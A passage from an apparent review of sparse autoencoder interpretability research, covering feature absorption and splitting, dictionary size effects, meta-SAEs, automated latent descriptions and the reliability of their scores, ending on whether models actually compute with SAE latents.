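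Absorption happens within a single dictionary. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) discusses an example from Chanin and colleagues, in which one latent responds to words beginning with S and another to the word "short". We would expect both to be active on "short", but the S latent is not. Anyone who trusted its label would wrongly conclude that the model hadn't represented the word's first letter. This error is hard to notice because the S latent works as described on most other words.

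### Why sparsity favours combinations

The same cause produced the "blue square" latent in the earlier example of colours and shapes. Leask and colleagues use a version with three colours and three shapes. Representing an object takes two active latents if there are six separate ones, one for each colour and each shape, but only one if there are nine combined ones, one for each colour-shape pair.

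Suppose the network stores the blue square as b + s, where b and s are perpendicular directions of length one. The separate latents each have a coefficient of 1, so the L1 norm is 2. The combined latent has the direction (b + s)/√2 and a coefficient of √2, so the L1 norm is about 1.41. The last column of the table gives the full loss, squared error plus λ times the L1 norm, for λ = 0.2. It uses the coefficients that minimize this loss, which are slightly smaller than the ones above because of shrinkage.

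| Dictionary | Latents | Active per object | L1 of the exact code | Loss at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate colours and shapes | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.38 |
| Combinations | 9 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.27 |

The sparsity penalty favours latents for combinations of colour and shape, even though the network stores the two separately. TopK with k = 1 also favours them, because a colour latent or a shape latent alone can't rebuild the object. With k = 2, both dictionaries rebuild it perfectly, so TopK favours neither.

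Combinations take up more of the dictionary, so they should appear mainly in larger SAEs. This is contrary to the expectation that a larger dictionary contains smaller units.

Absorption reduces the penalty in the same way but needs no extra latents. Let a be the direction for "begins with S" and g the direction for what is specific to "short". If the latent for "short" points along (a + g)/√2 instead of g, it alone can represent the word, and the L1 norm on "short" falls from 2 to 1.41. The codes of all other words stay the same. The latent can include the general direction because "short" always begins with S. A blue latent can't include "square", because many blue things are not square.

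### What smaller dictionaries leave out

Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching to find out what a larger dictionary adds. They copy a latent from a large SAE into a small one and measure how the error changes. If the error falls, the latent contributes information the small SAE lacked. If it rises, the small SAE probably represented the same information already, and the stitched SAE now includes it twice.

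"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compares eight SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 latents. Testing every combination of latents would have taken too long, so the paper sorts the latents in a larger SAE by how close their directions are to those in a smaller one. A latent counts as novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE is below 0.7, and as a reconstruction latent otherwise. This rule predicts fairly well whether adding the latent to the smaller SAE will lower or raise its reconstruction error.

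Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its similarity to the nearest latents in the smallest SAE was only about 0.3. Adding all 657 to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10%, so new information accounts for roughly half of the 18% difference in error between the two SAEs.

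Different training runs could also produce latents without counterparts, but this explains little here. Between SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a counterpart. (This is a more lenient test than the one-to-one matching in the seed studies, because several latents can share a counterpart.)

Reconstruction latents can't simply be added, so Leask and colleagues swapped them in groups, each time removing the similar latents from the smaller SAE. By adding novel latents and then swapping the rest, they could move gradually from 768 latents to 12,288. The additions raised the average number of active latents, and the swaps lowered it, as expected if the larger SAE represents much the same information with fewer active latents. They repeated the procedure with two public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, using a threshold of 0.4, and got a similar result.

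This is good evidence that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete. The largest is probably incomplete too, since doubling it from 49,152 to 98,304 latents still reduced the error from 1.21 to 1.14. But incompleteness alone would not be a serious problem for the third premise, because nobody expected 768 latents to cover everything GPT-2 represents, and one could always train a larger SAE.

Stitching provides less evidence about whether the latents are atomic. An equal mixture of two perpendicular latents has a similarity of 0.71 to each and barely counts as a reconstruction latent. An equal mixture of three has a similarity of 0.58 to each and counts as novel, even though it only combines existing latents. Some reconstruction latents did resemble several latents in the smaller SAE, as one would expect of combinations like "blue square".

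### Taking "Einstein" apart

Leask and colleagues tested atomicity more directly by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. For one of the GPT-2 dictionaries, this meta-SAE reconstructs each of the 49,152 directions from about four of its 2,304 "meta-latents". A latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system split into mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

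The meta-latents closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with that of the most similar ordinary latent, and retraining just the encoder, made the meta-SAE only slightly less accurate. Many latents in large dictionaries therefore seem to be partly combinations of what smaller dictionaries represent separately.

The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the decoder directions, far more than chance. By a rough calculation, 2,304 random directions, used four at a time, would explain only about 5% of the variance of other random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. But "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person" describe both Einstein and Max Planck, so whatever distinguishes the two may be in the unexplained 45%. If so, the Einstein latent contains something specific to Einstein as well as general components.

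Leask and colleagues also gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's active meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent's own description from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. But the four wrong options came from random latents, so a broad hint such as "sports" would often have been enough to identify a rugby latent.

Latents can share a component without one concept being made of another. Bricken and colleagues suggested that related latents point in similar directions because they have similar effects on the model's output. The Einstein direction might then point partly towards "Germany" because both make German names more likely, even if the model never builds the concept of Einstein from Germany and science. The meta-SAE results are good evidence that the latents are not independent of one another, but weaker evidence that the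 model builds them from meta-latents. Leask and colleagues don't claim to have found the canonical units, and are unsure whether any exist.

### What an optimal dictionary can contain

Dorrell asks what a dictionary must look like if training has fully succeeded. The analysis covers the standard loss with an L1 penalty and assumes that every input gets its best possible code, so an encoder's mistakes play no part. At an optimum, no small change to the dictionary or the codes can lower the loss. For two latents whose directions are at an angle θ, this implies that

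min z₂ ≤ (1 − cos θ) · mean z₂ ≤ max z₂

where z₂ is the second latent's coefficient. The minimum and maximum are over inputs on which the first latent is inactive, and the mean is over all inputs. The same must hold with the two latents exchanged. Roughly, each latent must still vary enough while the other is off. Two independent features that are each active only occasionally meet this condition easily.

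Suppose one latent represents a general feature, such as dogs, and another represents a more specific one, such as labradors. Whenever the dog latent is inactive, the labrador latent is too, so the minimum and maximum are both zero. The condition then requires 1 − cos θ = 0, so the two directions must be identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain a separate labrador latent that is active only when the dog latent is.

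Suppose a sparse autoencoder has perpendicular directions for its "dog" and "labrador" latents, and a text about labradors has coefficients of 1 and 0.5 on them. If we tilt the labrador direction towards the dog direction, by adding 0.1 times the dog direction and rescaling to unit length, the labrador latent supplies some of the dog component. The dog coefficient can then fall to 0.95, while the labrador coefficient rises only to about 0.502. The reconstruction is unchanged, but the L1 norm falls from 1.5 to about 1.452. Further tilting keeps lowering the norm, so the L1 penalty does not favour keeping the two latents separate.

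Splitting and absorption both avoid the problem by making the latents mutually exclusive. Splitting replaces the dog latent with one latent per breed. Absorption keeps a general dog latent, but it is inactive whenever a more specific latent is active, so it comes to mean "a dog of some other breed". Dorrell concludes that splitting is not evidence that a model lacks hierarchies. Splitting would occur even if the model had separate directions for "dog" and "labrador" and used both, because the training objective rules out a dictionary with the same structure.

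A small dictionary can distort the general latent in a different way. If it has a latent for dogs but is too small to also have one for labradors, a related condition on the reconstruction error forces the dog direction to include some of the labrador direction. A general latent in a small SAE may therefore also be a mixture.

The analysis also counts against the conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would reveal the true features. With an L1 penalty and enough latents, splitting continues until every separate direction from the offset b to the data has its own latent. In the notation used here, it stops only once no activation has a reconstruction error longer than λ/2. The final dictionary would then catalogue the data, even if a few simple features had generated all of it.

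Dorrell checked the pairwise condition on a public SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2. As the theory predicts, none of the roughly 14 million pairs formed by 3,700 sufficiently active latents violated the condition on the kind of text used for training. The condition can fail, however, and violations appeared when the same SAE processed code, French or German text, or activations from other layers. For example, a latent for French loan words was active so widely on French text that it was active whenever a more specific latent was.

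The pairwise test is still weaker than the number of pairs suggests, because the full condition applies to all latents jointly, and a dictionary can pass every pairwise test but fail the joint one. This happens, for example, when three colours have perpendicular latents and every object has exactly one colour. Dorrell also tested sets of up to 100 latents and found no violations, but these were only a sample of the possible sets. The theory does not cover TopK SAEs.

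### Which latents survive in larger dictionaries

Peng and colleagues provide the main evidence on the other side. Their theory (see the previous section) predicts that larger dictionaries keep the common atoms that smaller ones find and add rarer atoms. They tested this on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, using about 90 million embedded texts and TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents.

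The first test was whether latents persist as the dictionary grows. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 73% of the Gemini directions and 69% of the Nemotron directions had a match in all five larger dictionaries, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Matching by activity instead of direction gave 60% and 66%. More common latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

Since some latents change even when only the seed does, the fairest comparison is with a second run of the same size. Peng and colleagues trained three such runs for Gemini:

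| Latents | Matched in a second run of the same size | Matched in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

At 32,768 latents, increasing the dictionary size loses only slightly more latents than changing the seed, though there are only two larger dictionaries to match, compared with eight for the smallest dictionary. At 512 latents, a third of the latents reappear with a different seed but not in every larger dictionary, which suggests that many of them are reproducible mixtures.

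In the second test, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on different collections of text, some built from Wikipedia and some not. Between any two collections, 26% to 59% of the latents matched. As a baseline, they ran PCA on the same collections. Most pairs of collections shared close to 0% of their principal components, and no pair shared more than 15%.

The baseline shows that similar data don't automatically produce similar directions. But it exaggerates PCA's disadvantage by including all 3,072 or 4,096 components. Most of these explain little variance and probably have nearly equal eigenvalues, which makes their directions unstable. A comparison of the leading components, or of whole subspaces, would have been more favourable to PCA. The SAE result is impressive even without the baseline, because matches this close almost never arise by chance.

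The third test checked whether large dictionaries contain both general and specific concepts. Peng and colleagues used three hierarchies with known labels: the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each category, they found the single latent that identified it best and scored that latent on new examples. At every level of each hierarchy, the average score was highest for dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. If large dictionaries only split concepts into finer ones, the scores for continents and kingdoms should have fallen.

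Some general concepts disappeared at medium sizes and then returned. The table shows how often the Gemini latent that best identified words beginning with "a" was active on words with each two-letter beginning.

| Latents | Active at a time | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the dictionary with 2,048 latents, more specific latents covered most of the missing words, and their directions contained part of the general "a" direction. This pattern, called absorption, had mostly disappeared in the largest dictionary.

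### The effect of the wrong sparsity

Peng and colleagues explain the disappearance and return with an example about pets. Suppose every text about a cat has the activation "pet + cat" and every text about a dog has "pet + dog", where the three directions are perpendicular and have length one. The best solution depends on how many latents are available for this family of concepts:

| Latents available | Directions (before scaling) | Active per text | Squared error |
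|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2·pet + cat + dog | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | pet + cat; pet + dog | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | pet; cat; dog | 2 | 0 |

In this example, a dictionary with one or three latents has a latent that responds to both cats and dogs, but a dictionary with two does not. However, the training objective doesn't favor three latents over two, because the reconstruction error is zero either way and the third latent makes the code less sparse.

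The separate latents have an advantage in reconstruction only if the strengths of the concepts vary. For an activation of pet + 0.5·cat, the two combined latents leave a squared error of at least 0.08, while the three separate ones leave none. The theory assumes variation of this kind. In particular, it allows "cat" to be stronger than "pet". If the specific concept were never stronger, one could write

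z₁·pet + z₂·cat = (z₁ − z₂)·pet + z₂·(pet + cat)

with no negative coefficients, and the absorbed dictionary would be just as accurate as the separate one. Whether real activations vary enough is an empirical question.

Even with enough latents, an SAE must be able to activate enough of them at once. In the table of "a" words, the number of active latents rose from 32 to 128 along with the dictionary size, so either change could explain the return of the general latent. Peng and colleagues retrained dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 32,768 latents with 128 active in each, and the dip disappeared. They infer that too few active latents may be the main cause of splitting. This weakens the claim that lost general concepts return because the dictionary grows.

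Allowing more active latents is not always better. With 128 active instead of 32, the share of Gemini's 4,096 latents that persisted fell from 73% to 59%. In simulations with eight active atoms per input, some error in the number of active latents did little harm, but allowing far too few made the latents' activity much less consistent across dictionary sizes. Their directions were less affected, so a latent can keep its direction while responding to different inputs.

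Tighter sparsity may also fail to produce finer units. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the share of activity on each input that came from the ten most frequently active latents. The share was larger in sparser GPT-2 SAEs in 17 of 18 comparisons. Across the SAEs they studied, the latents that contributed most to the activity were harder to interpret and more often redundant. They leave open whether stronger sparsity divides features more finely or mainly suppresses the weaker latents.

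An L1 penalty can make dictionaries more reproducible, but it also favors latents that combine features, even where TopK favors neither combined nor separate ones. The more reproducible dictionary may therefore have less atomic latents.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Part of the disagreement arises because the two groups asked different questions. Peng and colleagues asked whether latents in a small dictionary survive in larger ones, while Leask and colleagues asked whether latents in a large dictionary are combinations. The answer to both can be yes. The 2,974 Gemini latents that persisted from the dictionary of 4,096 equal only about 2% of the largest dictionary, so their survival is little evidence of whether the other 98% are atomic.

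Both groups also decomposed latents, but in opposite ways. Leask and colleagues rebuilt the latents of a large dictionary from a smaller set. Peng and colleagues took a latent from the dictionary of 4,096 that responded to "transform", the Transformers films and electrical transformers, and rebuilt it from latents in the dictionary of 131,072. This required 17 terms, some of them negative. Writing one direction as a sum of others therefore doesn't show which directions are basic.

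The choice of sparsity probably explains some of the remaining difference. Leask and colleagues kept the sparsity penalty fixed, and the average number of active latents rose only from 35 to 44 as the dictionary grew 128-fold. Peng and colleagues quadrupled the number of active latents over a similar range of dictionary sizes. By their account, combinations should appear when a dictionary has plenty of latents but too few are active at once, which could have been the case for the GPT-2 dictionaries. They make the same prediction about Anthropic's large SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, in which latents for places in San Francisco cluster around one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

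The type of model may also matter. An embedding summarises a whole text and can plausibly be a sum of the text's topics. A language model's activation belongs to one token in one context, much as each object in the earlier example has one colour and one shape, so an SAE has many opportunities to learn combinations of token and context. In one of the larger dictionaries of Bricken and colleagues, more than a hundred latents responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. The 70% persistence in embedding models is therefore weak evidence that latents in language models are atomic. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the activations inside language models next. Varying the number of active latents and the type of penalty separately would show which explanation is right.

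The evidence so far suggests that ordinary SAE training does not find indivisible elements in language models. It doesn't settle whether such elements exist, because with some penalties an SAE can learn combined latents even when the model stores everything separately.

Looking for one right size may also be a mistake. Zhang and Wang call a unit atomic if it receives credit directly in an explanation and isn't divided further, so atomicity depends on the level of detail someone wants. Leask and colleagues similarly recommend trying several dictionary sizes for each task. When they used single latents to answer yes-or-no questions about text from eight datasets, the best dictionary size varied by dataset.

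## Whether people can say what a latent responds to

The fourth premise of the strongest claim is that people can describe the elements of the dictionary. This premise could hold even if the third fails, because a mixture can still be easy to describe, as the "blue square" latent was. Studying examples for 100,000 latents by hand would take too long, so researchers use language models to do it.

### How a language model describes a latent

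In automated interpretation, one language model describes a latent and another tests the description. Cunningham and colleagues used a procedure that researchers at OpenAI had developed for neurons:

1. Run the model under study on 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long, and record the latent's activity on every token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
2. Show GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest activity and ask what the latent responds to.
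3. Give only this description to GPT-3.5, and ask it to predict the latent's activity on every token of ten other fragments. Five of these have high activity and five are random.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activity, which is the latent's score.

Suppose a latent's activity on the five words "The judge read the verdict" is 0, 9, 0, 0 and 6. From the description "legal terms", a model might predict 0, 10, 0, 0 and 10, which has a correlation of 0.97 with the actual activity. From "verbs", it might predict 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0, for a correlation of −0.40.

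Real scores were much lower. Descriptions of the first five latents in one early layer scored between −0.11 and 0.57. "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19. "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored lowest because it is too vague to predict much.

Predicting a latent's activity on every token takes a lot of computation. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) asked yes-or-no questions instead, arguing that because a latent is usually inactive, whether it is active matters more than how strongly. In detection, the testing model sees a passage and the description, and judges whether the latent is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, the model sees a passage with some tokens marked, and judges whether those tokens fit the description. Fuzzing scores agreed best with human ratings of 81 descriptions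 (a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for the older method and 0.59 for detection).

The description also depends on which examples the describing model sees. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based on the examples where a latent was most active were precise but often failed when it was only weakly active. Descriptions based on examples from the whole range of activity could be too broad. Some latents had no simple pattern in their inputs but were easy to describe by their effects, such as one that made Gemma 2 9B produce words related to reputation.

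### The 2023 comparison with PCA

Cunningham and colleagues used the older procedure to compare SAE latents with neurons, random directions, principal components and ICA directions. They tested 150 directions from each method in each of Pythia-70M's six layers. SAE latents scored far higher than the others in the early layers. By layer 4 they scored about the same as ICA directions, and in the last layer, layer 5, they had little advantage over any of the alternatives.

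The researchers suggested that SAEs may work less well in later layers, or that later latents are harder to describe from their inputs. The second explanation is plausible, because the last layers prepare the output and GPT-4 had no information about a latent's effect on the output. The scores alone can't distinguish between the two.

The advantage didn't require an overcomplete dictionary. SAEs with fewer latents than dimensions scored about as well as larger ones, which suggests that sparsity matters more for describability than having extra directions. ICA did best among the alternatives, as one might expect, since it looks for directions with strongly non-Gaussian activity. But the link between a latent's kurtosis and its score was weak. (The paper gives the correlation as 0.24 in one place and 0.15 in another.)

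### Whether the comparison was fair to PCA

A principal coordinate can be positive or negative, and both ends of the axis may be meaningful. The emotion axis in Gemma, for example, ran from "optimistic" to "terrified". The procedure counted only one side of each direction as active, so it could describe at most one end.

Principal components are also dense, with each active on roughly half of all tokens, whereas an SAE latent has a threshold that removes most weak activity. To test whether this difference explained the result, Cunningham and colleagues limited PCA and ICA to the average number of directions an SAE used per token. Density accounted for only a small part of the SAEs' advantage. Paulo and colleagues later ran a similar check on neurons, keeping only the most active ones for each token. The neurons became easier to describe but still scored well below SAE latents.

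Mixing high-activity and random fragments could even favour dense directions. Suppose a direction's activity is 6, 10, 6 and 10 in one fragment and zero throughout another. Predicting 10 for every token of the first fragment and 0 for every token of the second gives a correlation of 0.94, although it explains none of the variation within the first. When Cunningham and colleagues used only random fragments, all the scores fell, but SAE latents still did best, especially in the early layers.

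The 150 principal components were the leading ones out of 512, which probably helped PCA. In an earlier test on a different type of layer, the same researchers found that roughly the first 30 of 2,048 components were easy to describe, while the rest did no better than neurons. However, leading components can be hard to describe whether PCA or an SAE finds them. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that the SAE latents that align with the top principal components are generally not immediately interpretable.

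The comparison therefore seems reasonably fair as a test of single directions. It is less fair as a test of how much each method reveals, because PCA often captures a concept in a plane or larger subspace. For example, the two components that contain the circle of weekdays would each score poorly alone. More recent benchmarks haven't provided a fairer test. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used collection of tests for SAEs, includes PCA but treats every component as an active latent. PCA then reconstructs perfectly with almost as many active latents as dimensions, so the benchmark doesn't compare it with SAEs at equal sparsity.

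### Good descriptions of random networks

If good descriptions of an SAE's latents show that it has found what a model learned, an SAE trained on a model that has learned nothing should get bad descriptions. Thomas Heap and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the ordinary models and on copies with random weights, some of which had weights matching the mean and variance of the originals. As another control, they gave a trained model a new random vector for every token, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared.

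In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control with random inputs scored near chance. The gap between the two versions was wider in the smallest model. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in their one-layer model.

The descriptions of latents in random networks may have been accurate. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations, and most words are rare, so an SAE can learn a latent that responds to a particular word, such as "cat". Heap and colleagues found that latents in random networks tended to respond to one or a few different tokens, while latents in later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Fuzzing scores don't measure this difference. A latent can score well by responding to any pattern that a language model can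 describe, and text contains many such patterns whether or not the network has been trained.

### SAEs with frozen parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used trained models but kept parts of the SAE random. In their main experiment, they trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The table shows the results for BatchTopK, a version of TopK that limits the average number of active latents over a batch instead of the number per token.

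| SAE | What stays random | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | nothing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | decoder directions must stay near their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | decoder directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | encoder directions | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Causal editing measures whether changing some latents can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others, such as which language its people speak. Korznikov and colleagues measured interpretability by the accuracy of predictions about whether a latent was active on a passage. They report 0.87 for their controls and 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

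The best-performing controls are only partly random. An interpretability score depends on when a latent is active. The encoder determines this, and the soft-frozen SAE's encoder is fully trained. When the encoder directions were random, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

Training can also change the soft-frozen decoder considerably. Each decoder direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. If u is the starting point, the direction 0.8u + 0.6v is allowed for any perpendicular unit vector v, so training can give a latent a similarity of 0.6 to almost any direction. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the minimum was raised to 0.95, which limits the similarity to v to 0.31, the causal editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68.

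The paper's summary also uses the best control for each measure, though no single control did best on all of them. In 30 comparisons across layers and models, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30, did significantly better at probing in 21, and did significantly better at causal editing in 20. It would be more accurate to say that the best controls came close to the trained SAEs than that they matched them.

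Even so, the gaps are small enough to undermine the usual interpretation of these scores. If an SAE with largely random decoder directions scores 0.87, a score of 0.90 is poor evidence that training found directions the model uses. But the controls' high scores don't show that ordinary SAEs failed to find the model's structure, because the test can't detect either success or failure. Korznikov and colleagues accept this and describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a rejection of SAEs.

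### Recovering known directions

Artificial data allow a more direct test, because researchers know the true directions. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct average sparsity.

| SAE design | Directions recovered, equal frequencies | Directions recovered, uneven frequencies |
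|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

With uneven frequencies, which are more realistic, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, and almost all the directions they recovered were among the most common ones. With equal frequencies, BatchTopK explained about two-thirds of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions. A sparse autoencoder can therefore explain much of the variance even when nearly all the directions it learned are wrong.

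Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on how many latents each input can activate, which allows fewer alternative solutions. In Gemma, partly frozen TopK SAEs scored about as well as fully trained ones, and they infer that TopK's advantage was an artefact of the artificial data. This doesn't follow, because one can't tell from the Gemma scores whether an SAE has recovered the right directions.

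The artificial test was also a hard one. The compressed-sensing condition described earlier requires on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions. For 20 active directions out of 3,200, that is about 100, which is all the dimensions the data had. For the Gemma SAEs, it is about 980, and 2,304 were available. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the failure rates may not carry over to language models. However, real features are correlated, unlike those in the artificial data, and this could make recovery harder.

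### How reliable the scores are

Comparisons between SAEs often depend on small differences in scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured the noise by running the SAEBench tests five times on the same SAE. The average interpretability score varied little, with a mean of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004, so the scores from two single runs would have to differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be reliable.

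A test can have low noise and still fail to tell similar SAEs apart. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably separated differences between the variants from ordinary variation between seeds and stages of training, and automated interpretability was not one of the seven. The most reliable measure of concepts was a form of sparse probing that used 113 datasets instead of the usual five.

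Two other tests failed more seriously because their scores could get worse as an SAE trained for longer. One of them removes the latents linked to a class. Whitening seemed to improve ReLU SAEs by 372% on this kind of test, so that improvement now looks less meaningful.

Scores for individual latents are much less stable than averages. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied the text collection, the random choice of examples, the describing model and the wording of the description. Together, these choices affected scores more than the type of SAE did, on all four measures and both models they tested. For the older correlation score on Pythia-160M, the random choice of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variance, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. On most measures, the ten highest-scoring latents under one random draw of examples overlapped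 with those under another about as much as chance would predict.

Van der Ben and colleagues found detection the most stable measure and fuzzing unreliable under every change they tried. This seems to conflict with the finding that fuzzing agrees best with human ratings. The reason may be that averaging hides errors on single latents, but the studies also used different models and settings.

A scoring test may also contain clues unrelated to the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 latents on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring latents. Passages that activated a latent had 1.9 marked tokens on average, while inactive passages had 3.6. With active and inactive passages weighted equally, a rule that only counted marks, and knew how many the inactive passages had, was right 96.9% of the time, compared with 83.8%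 for language models that read the descriptions. A rule that didn't know that number in advance still reached 90.2% on another 500 latents, compared with 84.4% for the language models.

This doesn't show that the language models were exploiting the clue, and removing it left one model's score unchanged. On ordinary passages without the clues, one scoring model's predictions correlated at 0.33 with actual activity when it read the right description, and at 0.01 when it read another latent's. Descriptions therefore contain some information about the latents. Chen also found no evidence that published rankings were wrong, but recommends reporting every score next to the best result a rule can achieve without reading the description.

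Scores are also somewhat consistent with other evidence about latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found noticeably higher detection scores for GPT-2 latents that recurred across seeds than for those that didn't.

### Latents that miss cases their label covers

A description can predict a latent's activity well in the usual test and still cover far more passages than the latent responds to. Suppose 1% of passages are about dogs, and a latent is active on a tenth of those and on no others. If the test uses 50 passages that activate the latent and 50 random ones that don't, the label "dogs" will be right more than 99% of the time on average, because few of the random passages are about dogs. The score barely reflects the fact that the latent is inactive on nine out of ten passages about dogs.

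In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) showed a language model 15 passages that activated a latent and asked it to write ten similar ones. They defined the latent's sensitivity as the share of the new passages that activate it. The language model doesn't see a description of the latent, so a bad description can't cause a low score.

Tian and colleagues applied the test to an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about a million latents. Of 1,347 latents with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) were active on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 (about 2%) on no more than a fifth. These shares are small, but the team had excluded rare latents and those that needed a longer context, which may have removed many of the difficult cases.

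People compared the new passages with the originals and found most of them suitable. They rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its usual examples, close to the 83% for real examples. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew in all seven types of SAE tested, a pattern that absorption would produce.

TopK can also make a latent miss cases. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, checked whether latents in GPT-2 stayed active when a text was paraphrased. For relatively rare latents, the average probability of staying active fell from 0.645 with 32 active latents to 0.497 with 128. Changing the dictionary size made little difference. Rare latents were often close to the cutoff, so a slight change in wording could push others above them.

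Allowing more active latents improved reconstruction but lowered sensitivity, so choosing the number by reconstruction error would make these latents less dependable. This also conflicts with the advice to allow more active latents so that general concepts don't get absorbed. However, a paraphrase can remove the word a latent tracks, in which case the latent should not activate. The "rare" latents in the study were active on 0.5% to 5% of activation vectors, so the study provides little evidence about much rarer ones.

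### Testing labels more closely

Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend treating a description as a hypothesis and testing whether it distinguishes the intended property from plausible alternatives. Random passages rarely test this, so Delisle and Tan added passages on which a latent was inactive but another latent with a similar direction was active. For example, the descriptions "citrus fruit" and "lemons" may do equally well against random passages, but a passage about oranges can distinguish them.

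Labels can be wrong even for latents that seem useful. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) examined the latents that best identified various properties of text. Some had labels that fitted the property, such as "references to female individuals" for a task about the sex of historical figures. Others had incorrect labels, or seemed unrelated to the property they helped predict. So a latent can predict a property well on one dataset without representing it.

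Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's main results with public SAEs for Llama 3.1. They found latents that looked interpretable, but also saw unexpected activations and had difficulty distinguishing latents with similar themes. Latents with nearly the same label aren't necessarily interchangeable if they activate on different texts.

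When a description of a latent fails, the problem may lie in the latent or in the description. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool to help researchers tell which. A latent may respond to unrelated things, or two latents may divide one concept arbitrarily. In other cases, the latent responds to a clear pattern that the describing model has missed, such as a shared word ending or the topic of the surrounding text. A new description can fix the second kind of failure but not the first, so a low score doesn't prove that people can't describe a latent.

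The tool compares descriptions from three language models and treats their agreement as a sign of reliability, while people review selected cases. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the models may share biases. For example, all three models could say that a latent responds to "coffee" and miss that it also responds to "coffin" if none of their examples contained that word.

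## Whether the model computes with these latents

Someone could use a description to predict a latent's activity perfectly without knowing what later layers do with it. The fifth premise of the strongest claim, that the model computes with the latents, therefore needs a different kind of evidence. Researchers have sought it by editing latents, comparing them with simpler tools and running models on SAE reconstructions. Some have also studied the steps between layers instead of the activations at one layer.

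### Presence, effect and use

Suppose an SAE has a latent for harmful requests. One claim about it is that the activations contain information about harm that someone can read out. Another is that changing the latent changes the output, for example from an answer to a refusal. A much stronger claim is that later layers use the latent, meaning that they read its direction as a single variable.

A latent can be computed from an activation, and adding its direction can change the output, even if the model doesn't compute with it. Suppose the next layer uses an activation's two coordinates separately, and a latent points along (0.6, 0.8). Anyone can compute 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ from the activation, and adding the latent's direction changes the output by raising both coordinates, but no part of the model uses that sum.

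Joshi and colleagues use refusals to illustrate what each kind of evidence supports. If a layer's activations predict whether a model will refuse, we can conclude that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If an edit makes the model refuse, we can conclude that such edits work under the tested conditions, but not that we have found the refusal mechanism or that the edit will work on new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, can be very accurate even when pushing activations along the same direction has no reliable effect.

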